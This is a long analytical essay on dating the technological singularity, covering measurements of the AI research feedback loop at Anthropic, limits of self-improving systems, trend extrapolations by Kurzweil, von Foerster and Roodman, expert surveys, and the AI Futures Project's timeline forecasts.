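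With a return of 1, the loop keeps up its pace only if a 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to at least 1 per cent more research effort. That gain corresponds to only 0.065 points, so a full point has to increase research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

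No study had measured this effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated it from the previous year and a half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 alongside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. There was then no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. By the time of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that they were about four times as productive with AI as without it. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive.

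Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation very rough, and small changes to it can reverse the result. Each row after the first in this table changes one assumption:

| Assumption | Needed per point | Estimated per point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Research effort grows ninefold a year | 31% | 9% |
| Engineers became twice as productive | 15% | 4% |
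| The fourfold gain came entirely in the last 8 points | 15% | 19% |

All of these alternatives are plausible. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from threefold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only the initial training of a model. Research effort may have grown faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had risen a hundredfold in six months. The calculation also uses the productivity gain from one model, Mythos Preview, but the ECI score from another, Opus 4.8.

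Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. They add that research speeds up by less than people's productivity does, because it also needs experiments. Both points would put the true value below 9 per cent. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey on similar grounds. It found that the survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at judging such effects. Technical workers in METR's own survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

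However, the estimate is an average over the whole period, and the latest point may have helped research much more than the first. Cunningham and colleagues observed that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore concluded that the feedback was still too weak but was strengthening, and they did not rule out that it would soon become strong enough.

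METR collected a newer figure on a visit to Anthropic, where staff using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. That is twice the gain staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At 15 per cent per point, a doubling takes five points, so if the internal model scores less than five points above Mythos 5, these reports would put the loop over the threshold by Cunningham and colleagues' method. But the figure comes from interviews and informal polls on the company's messaging system, which have the weaknesses that METR criticised in May. It also fits badly with METR's other findings, because if people were really 12 times as productive at everything that matters, one would expect models to improve much more than twice as fast.

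The doubling that METR found does not show that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic's staff and computing power were growing throughout. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause, but much of the progress may still have depended on its continued growth. To test the loop properly, a company would have to hold its staff and computing power fixed for a time and see whether research still accelerated. A company competing to build the best model has little reason to do that.

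METR looked for bottlenecks and, according to The Indian Express, saw no evidence of significant ones that would prevent further progress. If that is right, it weakens the argument that a shortage of experiments or human judgement will soon stop the acceleration. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR looked or what it counted as significant.

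### What happens when AI works alone

An experiment that METR published in July 2026 gives reason to doubt that more AI labour alone would keep the loop going. Cunningham and several colleagues had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. They compared the agents' speed-up per dollar with the cost of human work, which they estimated from interviews with contributors at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while human researchers kept finding improvements for longer. Cunningham compares the agents to apple pickers who quickly take the fruit within reach, after which extra pickers add little.

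The result gives some support to the suspicion that extra copies of an AI researcher would add less than extra people do. However, the agents' cost curve came from a single run on a small model, and better agents might find harder improvements.

Most published AI systems that try to improve themselves also stop improving after a few rounds, according to a review, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026). In Self-Refine, for example, a language model criticises and rewrites its own answer, but the gains run out after a few repetitions. Other researchers found that models often make their answers worse when they revise them without outside feedback. The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further and rewrites its own code, but it still needs benchmarks that people designed to tell whether a change has helped.

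Zhang and colleagues use an existing classification to explain how these systems differ from Good's idea. A system can change its own code without getting better at anything, as some computer viruses do. It can get better at tasks while its method of improvement stays the same, and then its gains shrink. Or it can improve its ability to improve, which is what an intelligence explosion requires. They conclude that no system in use has convincingly done the third. They suggest that a system would first need an adequate description of its own workings, and they find no evidence that current models have one.

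Their review is a reasonable rebuttal to the claim that a language model could become superintelligent by revising its own output. It applies less to the loop at Anthropic, where people choose the directions, powerful computers test each idea, and the result is a newly trained model rather than a revised answer. Human researchers still control that process, and according to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

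Anthropic told investors that it does not expect to be able to safely let Claude design successive generations of leading models without meaningful human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. It also warned that the data it uses to measure the pace of progress arrive late, so it might not recognise a sharp acceleration until after it had happened.

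## Dating the singularity by extending trends

Forecasters dated the singularity decades before anyone could measure a feedback loop in AI research. Most of them took a quantity that had long grown steadily, such as the computing power a dollar buys, and extended its curve to the level at which they expected machines to match or overtake people. They had to choose the quantity, the shape of the curve and the level that counts as arrival, and each choice can move the date by decades. A forecaster who uses a hyperbola doesn't have to choose a level, because the curve becomes infinite on a particular date.

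### Comparing computers with brains

Good made one of the earliest forecasts in a 1965 paper, where he considered it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. They did not, but his forecast is hard to grade because that wording allows for almost even odds of failure.

Moravec compared the computing power of machines with that of the human brain. He first estimated that computers would catch up in about 2010, and later moved the date to about 2040. Kurzweil quotes Moravec's 1999 book *Robot*, which describes the robots of the 2040s as our "evolutionary heirs".

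A forecaster can be badly wrong about the brain's computing power without moving the forecast date very far. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every year, and matching the brain takes a thousand times more than estimated, computers catch up only about ten years later. But extending the trend only predicts when the hardware will be cheap enough. If nobody knows how to program an intelligent machine by then, the singularity won't happen on that date.

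Vinge also relied mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. In 1993, he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named calendar years because AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising success within thirty years. As he expected, such intelligence did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 has not yet passed.

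### Kurzweil's law and the year 2029

Kurzweil's dates come from his law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he complained that people misunderstand the future because they expect it to resemble the present. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he illustrated the law with computers, which engineers first designed on paper and assembled by hand, and later designed with the help of other computers. In his 2005 book, he added a second reason for acceleration. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in improving it, so the growth rate itself rises.

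He predicts human-level AI in 2029. In 2005, he expected supercomputers to have enough power to emulate human intelligence by 2010, and personal computers by 2020. He also expected researchers to scan the brain in ever finer detail, work out how each region operates, and have good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. With both the hardware and the software, a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that a judge exchanging text messages with it could not tell it from a person.

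Kurzweil kept the 2029 date in his 2024 book. He has a bet with Mitch Kapor on the Turing test, and they made their version much harder than others. He also said that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass, because solving any mathematical problem instantly would reveal that it wasn't human.

By 2026, the date looked much less far-fetched than it had in 2005. But the leading AI systems had learned mostly from enormous quantities of human writing, rather than being built by copying the brain region by region, as Kurzweil had described. If a machine passes the test in 2029, he will have been right about the year and the importance of cheap computing, but largely wrong about where the software would come from.

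### The arithmetic behind 2045

Kurzweil treats human-level AI as a precursor to the singularity, which he dates to 2045. He predicts that the machine intelligence created that year will be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today".

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation. Kurzweil assumed that a human brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second. Ten billion brains, a rounded-up figure for humanity, would perform 10^26. He then estimated how much computing power people would buy each year. The table assumes that they spend a trillion dollars a year in both periods:

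| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10^17 | 10^26 |
| Calculations per second for $1 trillion | 10^26 | 10^35 |
| Compared with all human brains | equal | a billion times as many |

By this calculation, new machines match all of humanity in the early 2030s. Kurzweil put the singularity later, when machines would have a billionfold lead, as the point where people lose track of events. That threshold does not follow from the arithmetic, and a thousandfold lead would have given an earlier date.

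Kurzweil's dates also require computing to grow a billionfold, or about thirty doublings, between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. He wrote in 2005 that the power of information technology was doubling about every year, and at that pace thirty doublings would take thirty years. To fit them into about thirteen years, computing would have to double roughly every five months. The 2045 date therefore depends on his claim that the growth rate will keep rising.

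His later figures do not support that claim. In 2024, Kurzweil wrote that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling about every sixteen months, and that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much as in 2005. Yearly doubling from 2005 to 2023 would have given about 260,000 times as much. At sixteen months per doubling, the billionfold increase would take forty years and end in the 2070s.

Kurzweil nevertheless wrote that the world had "kept on schedule". He kept the date but changed what he predicted would happen by then. In his 2024 book, he says that by 2045 people will have extended their minds "many millions-fold" by connecting their brains to computers. The original forecast gave a multiple in the billions. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but a multiple in the millions is much easier to reach. The unchanged date is therefore weak evidence that the original forecast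 is holding up.

### Curves that level off

The physicist Theodore Modis objects that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential. In his view, real growth follows an S-shaped, or logistic, curve, which rises almost exponentially at first, slows as it nears a limit and then flattens. The trouble for a forecaster is that the early parts of the two curves look alike. Suppose one quantity doubles every year without limit, and another starts out almost as fast but can never exceed 1,000:

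| Year | Exponential | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years, the difference is smaller than the error in most historical data, but after fifteen years the exponential forecast is more than thirty times too high.

Kurzweil often points to the "knee of the curve", where barely noticeable growth becomes explosive. Modis answers that if the process is logistic, the quantity will grow only about another hundredfold after that point. An exponential curve also has no actual knee, because the point where it seems to take off depends on the chart's scale. Yearly doubling seems to take off around year five on a chart whose vertical axis ends at 100, but around year fifteen if the axis ends at 100,000.

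Kurzweil accepts that any one technology follows an S-curve. He argues that the pressure to find a replacement grows as the old technology levels off, and that performance keeps growing exponentially across the whole sequence. Computing has already passed from electromechanical devices to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He also calculated that physics allows trillions of times more computing than the singularity requires.

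This is a good reason to doubt that progress will stop when one kind of chip reaches its limits. But four successful changes of technology do not guarantee that a fifth will come, or come on time. Kurzweil expected integrated circuits to slow down by about 2020 and thought nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, were the most likely replacement. In 2026, AI companies still trained their models on silicon chips. The sixteen-month doubling time suggests that the trend has continued but slowed, which fits neither a strict exponential nor an early ceiling.

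### A countdown that always ends today

Kurzweil's broadest evidence for acceleration is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". It plots major events in the history of life and technology by how long ago each one happened and how many years passed before the next. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line. The gaps between events shrink from two billion years, between the first life and the first complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

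The line depends on what counts as an event. If someone lists the telephone, the computer and the personal computer separately but treats the whole spread of farming as one event, the recent events will be closer together because of how the person divided up history.

Kurzweil anticipated the suspicion that he had picked events to suit his theory. He answered it by plotting fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, which showed the same trend. The trend also held when Modis merged thirteen lists into 28 "canonical milestones".

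But the fifteen lists are not fully independent. Two are by Modis, and many contain the same events. More importantly, their compilers all lived at about the same time and knew far more about recent centuries than remote ones. Suppose a historian remembers one great event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000, and so on down to ten. Each gap is nine-tenths of the time since the earlier event, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart. That line could appear because history accelerated or because the historian remembers less about the distant past. Adding more lists by people with the same memories averages out disagreements about dates but cannot show which explanation is right.

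The blogger Kevin Drum found a different problem when he reviewed the book for the *Washington Monthly* in September 2005. Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the review. Drum extended the line to the previous month, and it implied that inventions as important as the computer should by then be arriving about a week apart. By that trend, he wrote, the singularity should have been imminent rather than forty years away.

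Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend such a chart. Its time axis measures time before the present on a logarithmic scale, so it cannot show the future. He said its only purpose was to show that change had accelerated in the past, and that a forecast needs an ordinary time axis. He was right about the chart, but his reply means that the "Countdown to Singularity" cannot show when the singularity will happen.

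The technology writer Kevin Kelly later extended the argument in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He pointed out that the chart's line always ends at the date when someone draws it, so anyone who had drawn it in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was happening then.

Kelly similarly argues that the latest stretch of an exponential curve always looks almost vertical on an ordinary chart, but if you redraw the chart ten years later, that stretch looks nearly flat and a new steep one follows it. This counts against Kurzweil's description of the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth". Kurzweil can reply that the speed of human thought provides a fixed standard, because people without enhancements can't keep up beyond some definite pace. That is reasonable, but we can't tell what that pace is from the steepness of the curve.

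Kelly's argument does not rule out a sudden transformation. When a reader of his Substack newsletter objected that a change in the rules of society does not have to depend on the rate of progress, Kelly agreed and wrote that such a change could come "any day now".

### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

A chart avoids Kelly's trap if its time axis counts back from a date estimated from the data, because that date does not move as the years pass. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published such a chart in *Science* in 1960. Their paper was about world population, not intelligent machines, but it is the best-known case of a hyperbola extended to a specific date.

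Population models at the time usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people differ because they can communicate. A larger population can form more effective coalitions against nature, so it might grow faster. They therefore let the percentage growth rate rise with the population, and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. With *N* as the number of people and *t* as the year, they got:

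*N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99*

The number in brackets is the time left until the population becomes infinite. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population doubles each time the years left fall by half. In the power law for AI capability, *r* is about 2. The fraction 0.87 of a year gives 13 November, a Friday in 2026.

The curve fitted two thousand years of history with a typical error of about 7 per cent. Von Foerster and his colleagues said that Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They thought they could predict it to within about ten. These figures measure how precisely the data fix the date if the formula continues to hold, not how likely it is to hold.

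For several decades, it seemed to hold. Stuart Umpleby lists two follow-up papers in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. As late as 1994, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, there were more people than the formula predicted. Then the two separated quickly:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions, approximate) |
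|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

The formula's value for 2020 is 179 billion divided by 6.87^0.99, or about 27 billion, nearly three and a half times the real figure. The published margin of error, 5.5 years either way, is too small to explain the difference. Moving doomsday to 2032 and leaving the rest of the formula unchanged still gives about 15 billion people. The original doomsday date has now passed, and the population did not become infinite as the formula predicted.

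The growth rate shows when the formula stopped fitting. The formula predicted growth of about 1.7 per cent a year in 1968 and over 14 per cent in 2020. According to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the actual rate peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Because growth exceeded the predicted rate in the 1960s, population stayed ahead of the prediction long after the peak, and a forecaster who checked only the total would have seen no sign of trouble for about a quarter of a century.

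In most of the world, women had fewer children while living standards rose, a change demographers call the demographic transition. For most of history, extra output had fed more people, but now it made each person richer instead, and the formula could not represent that change. *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the formula's failure to its neglect of finite resources. Finite resources would prevent an infinite population, but they do not explain why growth slowed when it did.

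According to the same article, a hyperbola with an exponent of 1.17 and a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well. So a good fit to past data does not determine the date, even if the curve is assumed to be a hyperbola.

Von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported in 1960 that he was using the equation to attract attention. He and his colleagues wanted people to limit the average family to just over two children. Their article warned of what would happen if people's behaviour stayed the same, but it later changed.

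### Roodman's fit to the world economy

In 2020, David Roodman took up the problem using gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, instead of population. He thought output was a better sign of the capacity to innovate. His series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and reaches $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The early figures are rough. For 10,000 BCE, he multiplied an estimated four million people by a subsistence income of $400.

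These data also lie close to a hyperbola, but Roodman added random disturbances to the equation to allow for shocks such as plagues, wars and financial crises. He then ran it 10,000 times from 2019. The year in which output becomes infinite varies from run to run, and he estimated the median as 2047. The 95 per cent confidence range of 16 years either way describes the uncertainty in that median, not the spread of years across the runs.

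Under the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is only 1 in 10^69. This figure accounts for random events but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong. Starting the same model in 10,000 BCE gives a median date of 1527 for output becoming infinite, and in some simulated histories this happens before 3000 BCE.

Roodman tested the equation by fitting it to the data up to a given year and checking where the next real figure fell among the simulated ones. If the model were right, the real figures would be spread evenly across the percentiles of the simulations. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least nine-tenths of the simulations, because the industrial revolution was a sharper break than the model allows. The four figures since 1990 were all low compared with the simulations. Growth in recent decades has been slower and steadier than hyperbolic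 growth would be, as population growth also was before the predicted doomsday date.

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by about 3.7 per cent a year. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of Roodman's, reports that the model gives an even chance of growth reaching 30 per cent a year by 2043. At that rate, the economy would double in less than three years.

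Roodman's model still deserves more weight than a curve fitted to data points, because standard economic theory can produce the same behaviour. He imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which yields one unit of output. If investment doubles all four, output rises fourfold, because the economy has twice the resources and uses each twice as well. The larger output is then invested in four more units of each input, which triples them and raises output ninefold, to 36. Growth keeps speeding up because a richer society can invest more in technology. Economists usually avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the society becomes.

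In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) used the demographic transition to explain why growth stopped accelerating. Over the past 10,000 years, more output supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output further. This loop weakened once families stopped growing with income. That accounts for both the long acceleration and the steady growth of income per person in the richest countries over the last 150 years. It also explains why von Foerster's curve and Roodman's both overestimate recent growth.

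On this account, extending the curve to 2047 assumes that something will replace the lost link between output and the number of people having ideas. Roodman considers AI the most plausible candidate, and economic models in which AI systems do the research include such a link. But the historical data contain no AI researchers, so they cannot show when that link will form or how strong it will be.

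Roodman does not expect output to become infinite, because innovations take time to spread. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up as it grows, output in the simulation shot upwards and then collapsed as the resources ran out. In the technical paper behind the essay, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), he concluded that the world economy tends in the long run towards instability rather than steady growth. That conclusion is much easier to defend than the year 2047, since it does not require the old curve to continue.

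## Dating the singularity by expert surveys and research models

Forecasters can also survey experts or model the research that would produce more capable machines, instead of extending a curve. Hardly any of these forecasts give a date for the singularity itself. Surveys usually ask when machines will be able to do all human work, expert panels estimate when AGI will exist, and modellers try to date when AI can take over AI research. A machine that matches people at every job might still improve no faster than today's systems do, so inferring a date for the singularity from any of these forecasts requires a further argument about the feedback loop.

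### What AI researchers expect

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI venues. It mainly asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives three estimates, such as the years by which they see a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of this. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. The headline date is the year when the average curve reaches 50 per cent.

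In the newest edition, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, that year is 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The previous edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gave 2047. Both also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation:

| Survey taken in | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
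| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. But in the newest survey it is 56 years later. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. Perhaps respondents think of things computers already do when they read "every task", but picture a surgeon or a judge when they read "every occupation".

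AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests replacing the single year with a range that combines the answers to both questions. Combined this way, the 2023 answers give a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. This range is a better summary than either median, which would hide a disagreement of half a century.

AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the year by which a milestone has a given probability of being reached, and the other half for the probability that it will be reached by a given year. The second question tends to produce later dates.

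The sample also has weaknesses. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, about 10 per cent responded, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts drew its list from. The answers date from December 2024, 21 months before publication, so they do not reflect AI developments in 2025 or 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a bias in the other direction, since people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it.

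*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports an older survey, from 2012 and 2013, that did ask several groups of experts about superintelligence. The median respondent put even odds on high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and expected superintelligence within thirty years after that. Müller and Bostrom only required machines to do most professions as well as a typical human, a much lower standard than AI Impacts uses. The difference between a forecast of 2045 from their survey and one of 2042 from the newest survey is therefore larger than the three-year gap suggests.

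### Opinions on the explosion itself

In 2016, AI Impacts and its collaborators asked researchers about the explosion directly, and they published the answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* in 2017. They put forward an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. They then asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct:

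| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

Half of the respondents leaned against the argument and fewer than a third leaned towards it. In the 2022 edition, the median answer was "about even". Neither result gives a date for an explosion, because the argument starts with AI already doing the research.

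Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The researchers agreed that recursive improvement was possible, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company staff see unreleased systems, but they also have a financial and professional stake in rapid progress, so it's hard to know whose view deserves more weight. The split suggests that a survey drawn mainly from universities will give later dates than one drawn from companies.

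### Panels and forecasting platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. In April and May 2026, it asked them about an AGI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much as human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that such a system would exist before 2100, as judged by most panelists. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

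The 2050 date is conditional on arrival before 2100, though people often quote it without that condition. The experts gave an 80 per cent chance of arrival before 2100 and put half of that before 2050, so the chance by 2050 is only about 40 per cent. They also put a quarter of the conditional probability before 2039 and three-quarters before 2065, which gives roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065. Even odds therefore come in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine median answers to different questions.

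The question's wording can also make the answers later. Someone who expects the machine in 2045 but thinks colleagues will argue about it until 2050 would have to answer 2050. This kind of question has already led the Forecasting Research Institute to correct an earlier report, according to a discussion of the institute's launch post. A reader had pointed out that the report presented forecasts of what the panel would say as plain probabilities.

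On Metaculus, a website that pools the forecasts of anyone who signs up, two definitions of AGI have produced dates several years apart. The easier question asks for a "weakly general" system that can pass a set of tests, including a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder one has a tougher Turing test and also requires the system to physically assemble a model car from instructions. Forecasters have recently put the first at about 2028 and the second in the early 2030s. The date for the harder question has moved about two decades earlier since the start of 2022, and much of that shift came within a few months that year, when several impressive AI systems appeared.

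### From task lengths to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In the group's forecasting model, AI first takes over coding, then acquires "research taste" (the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them), and finally drives an intelligence explosion that ends in superintelligence.

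The first stage ends when AI becomes an "automated coder", meaning that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original model dated this from METR's time horizons, using the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. If an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, the April 2026 horizon of about an hour and a half had to double a little over ten times. At four months per doubling, that takes about three and a half years, until late 2029. The full model can give an earlier date because it allows each doubling to come faster than the last. It also accounts for AI speeding up its own development by tracking "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it.

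Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, show how much the forecast date depends on the required horizon. Kokotajlo lowered that horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which removes about one and a half doublings, or six months, from the simple calculation. He also shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Together with new test results, these changes moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

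By August, the group considered the method seriously flawed. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

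In the simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. He assumed that the extra speed, uplift minus one, doubles every five months. It has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a forecast of May 2028 for the automated coder.

The forecast date depends heavily on the starting figure for uplift, and the evidence for that figure is poor. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of about 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to about September 2027. The three methods nonetheless gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. His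 overall median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a one-in-ten chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

An automated coder would still need researchers to decide which experiments are worth running. In the second stage, AI systems gain research taste as effective compute grows, until they become what the group calls superhuman AI researchers. A company would then choose AI researchers alone over a team of the best human researchers without AI. In the third stage, these AI researchers drive the feedback loop up to superintelligence. The August version also accounts for generation time, the time a company needs to train a new model before it can use a software improvement. This change made the fastest explosions less likely.

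### The November update

METR's report on Anthropic changed the group's forecasts again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026 at less than 4 per cent. On 10 November, all the forecasters in the group said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

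They reached these figures in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in research taste along a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extending the uplift that staff reported gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures for automated research tasks, late 2027. They got February 2027 by running their full model many times and keeping only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up.

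Most of these methods rely on Anthropic's figures or on METR's report about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true speed-up is nearer METR's low figure of 1.3, most of the dates move later together. The February date is the weakest, because its model gave the observed result less than a 4 per cent chance, which most likely means that something in the model is wrong. Keeping only the runs that matched that result does not fix such a fault. Lifland and colleagues discussed several possible faults but reached no firm conclusion, and wrote that they had published quickly because the subject was urgent.

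The group's dates have also moved back and forth. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported in January 2026 that the group's new model predicted superintelligence in 2034, several years later than in *AI 2027*. Ten months later, the group thought something close to superintelligence was quite possible in 2027. A date that can move by years within one year should carry wide error bars. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He worried that people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, not just a possibility.

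Definitions explain only part of the gap between 2027 and the panel's 2050. A superhuman AI researcher needn't be able to practise law, so it could arrive well before AGI. But an AI that surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks would nearly meet or exceed the panel's definition. The AI Futures forecasters gave it at least a 35 per cent chance before 2028, while the panel's answers imply about 20 per cent by 2039. The two groups therefore also disagree about how fast AI will improve. Some of that disagreement may arise because the panel answered six months before METR's report.

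### How good past forecasts have been

The best-known study of older predictions is *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts and those in earlier predictions that had already failed. A date about twenty years away is convenient for a forecaster because it is close enough to matter but too far off for anyone to check soon.

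A habit of always predicting "about twenty years" probably doesn't explain the change in AI Impacts' survey dates, though that doesn't make the newest date, 2042, correct. That date fits the habit, since it was 18 years away when researchers answered in 2024, but the wait was 45 years in the 2016 survey, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. If researchers always said "about twenty years", the date would move one year later every year. Instead, it moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024.

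In the last few years, most panels have underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and experts put it at 8.6 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that AI systems did so in July 2025. In the panel's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI's 80 per cent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

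Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider set of forecasts, including his own. He had expected more progress than most of the panel, predicting that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and by a small margin. Todd suggests that what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

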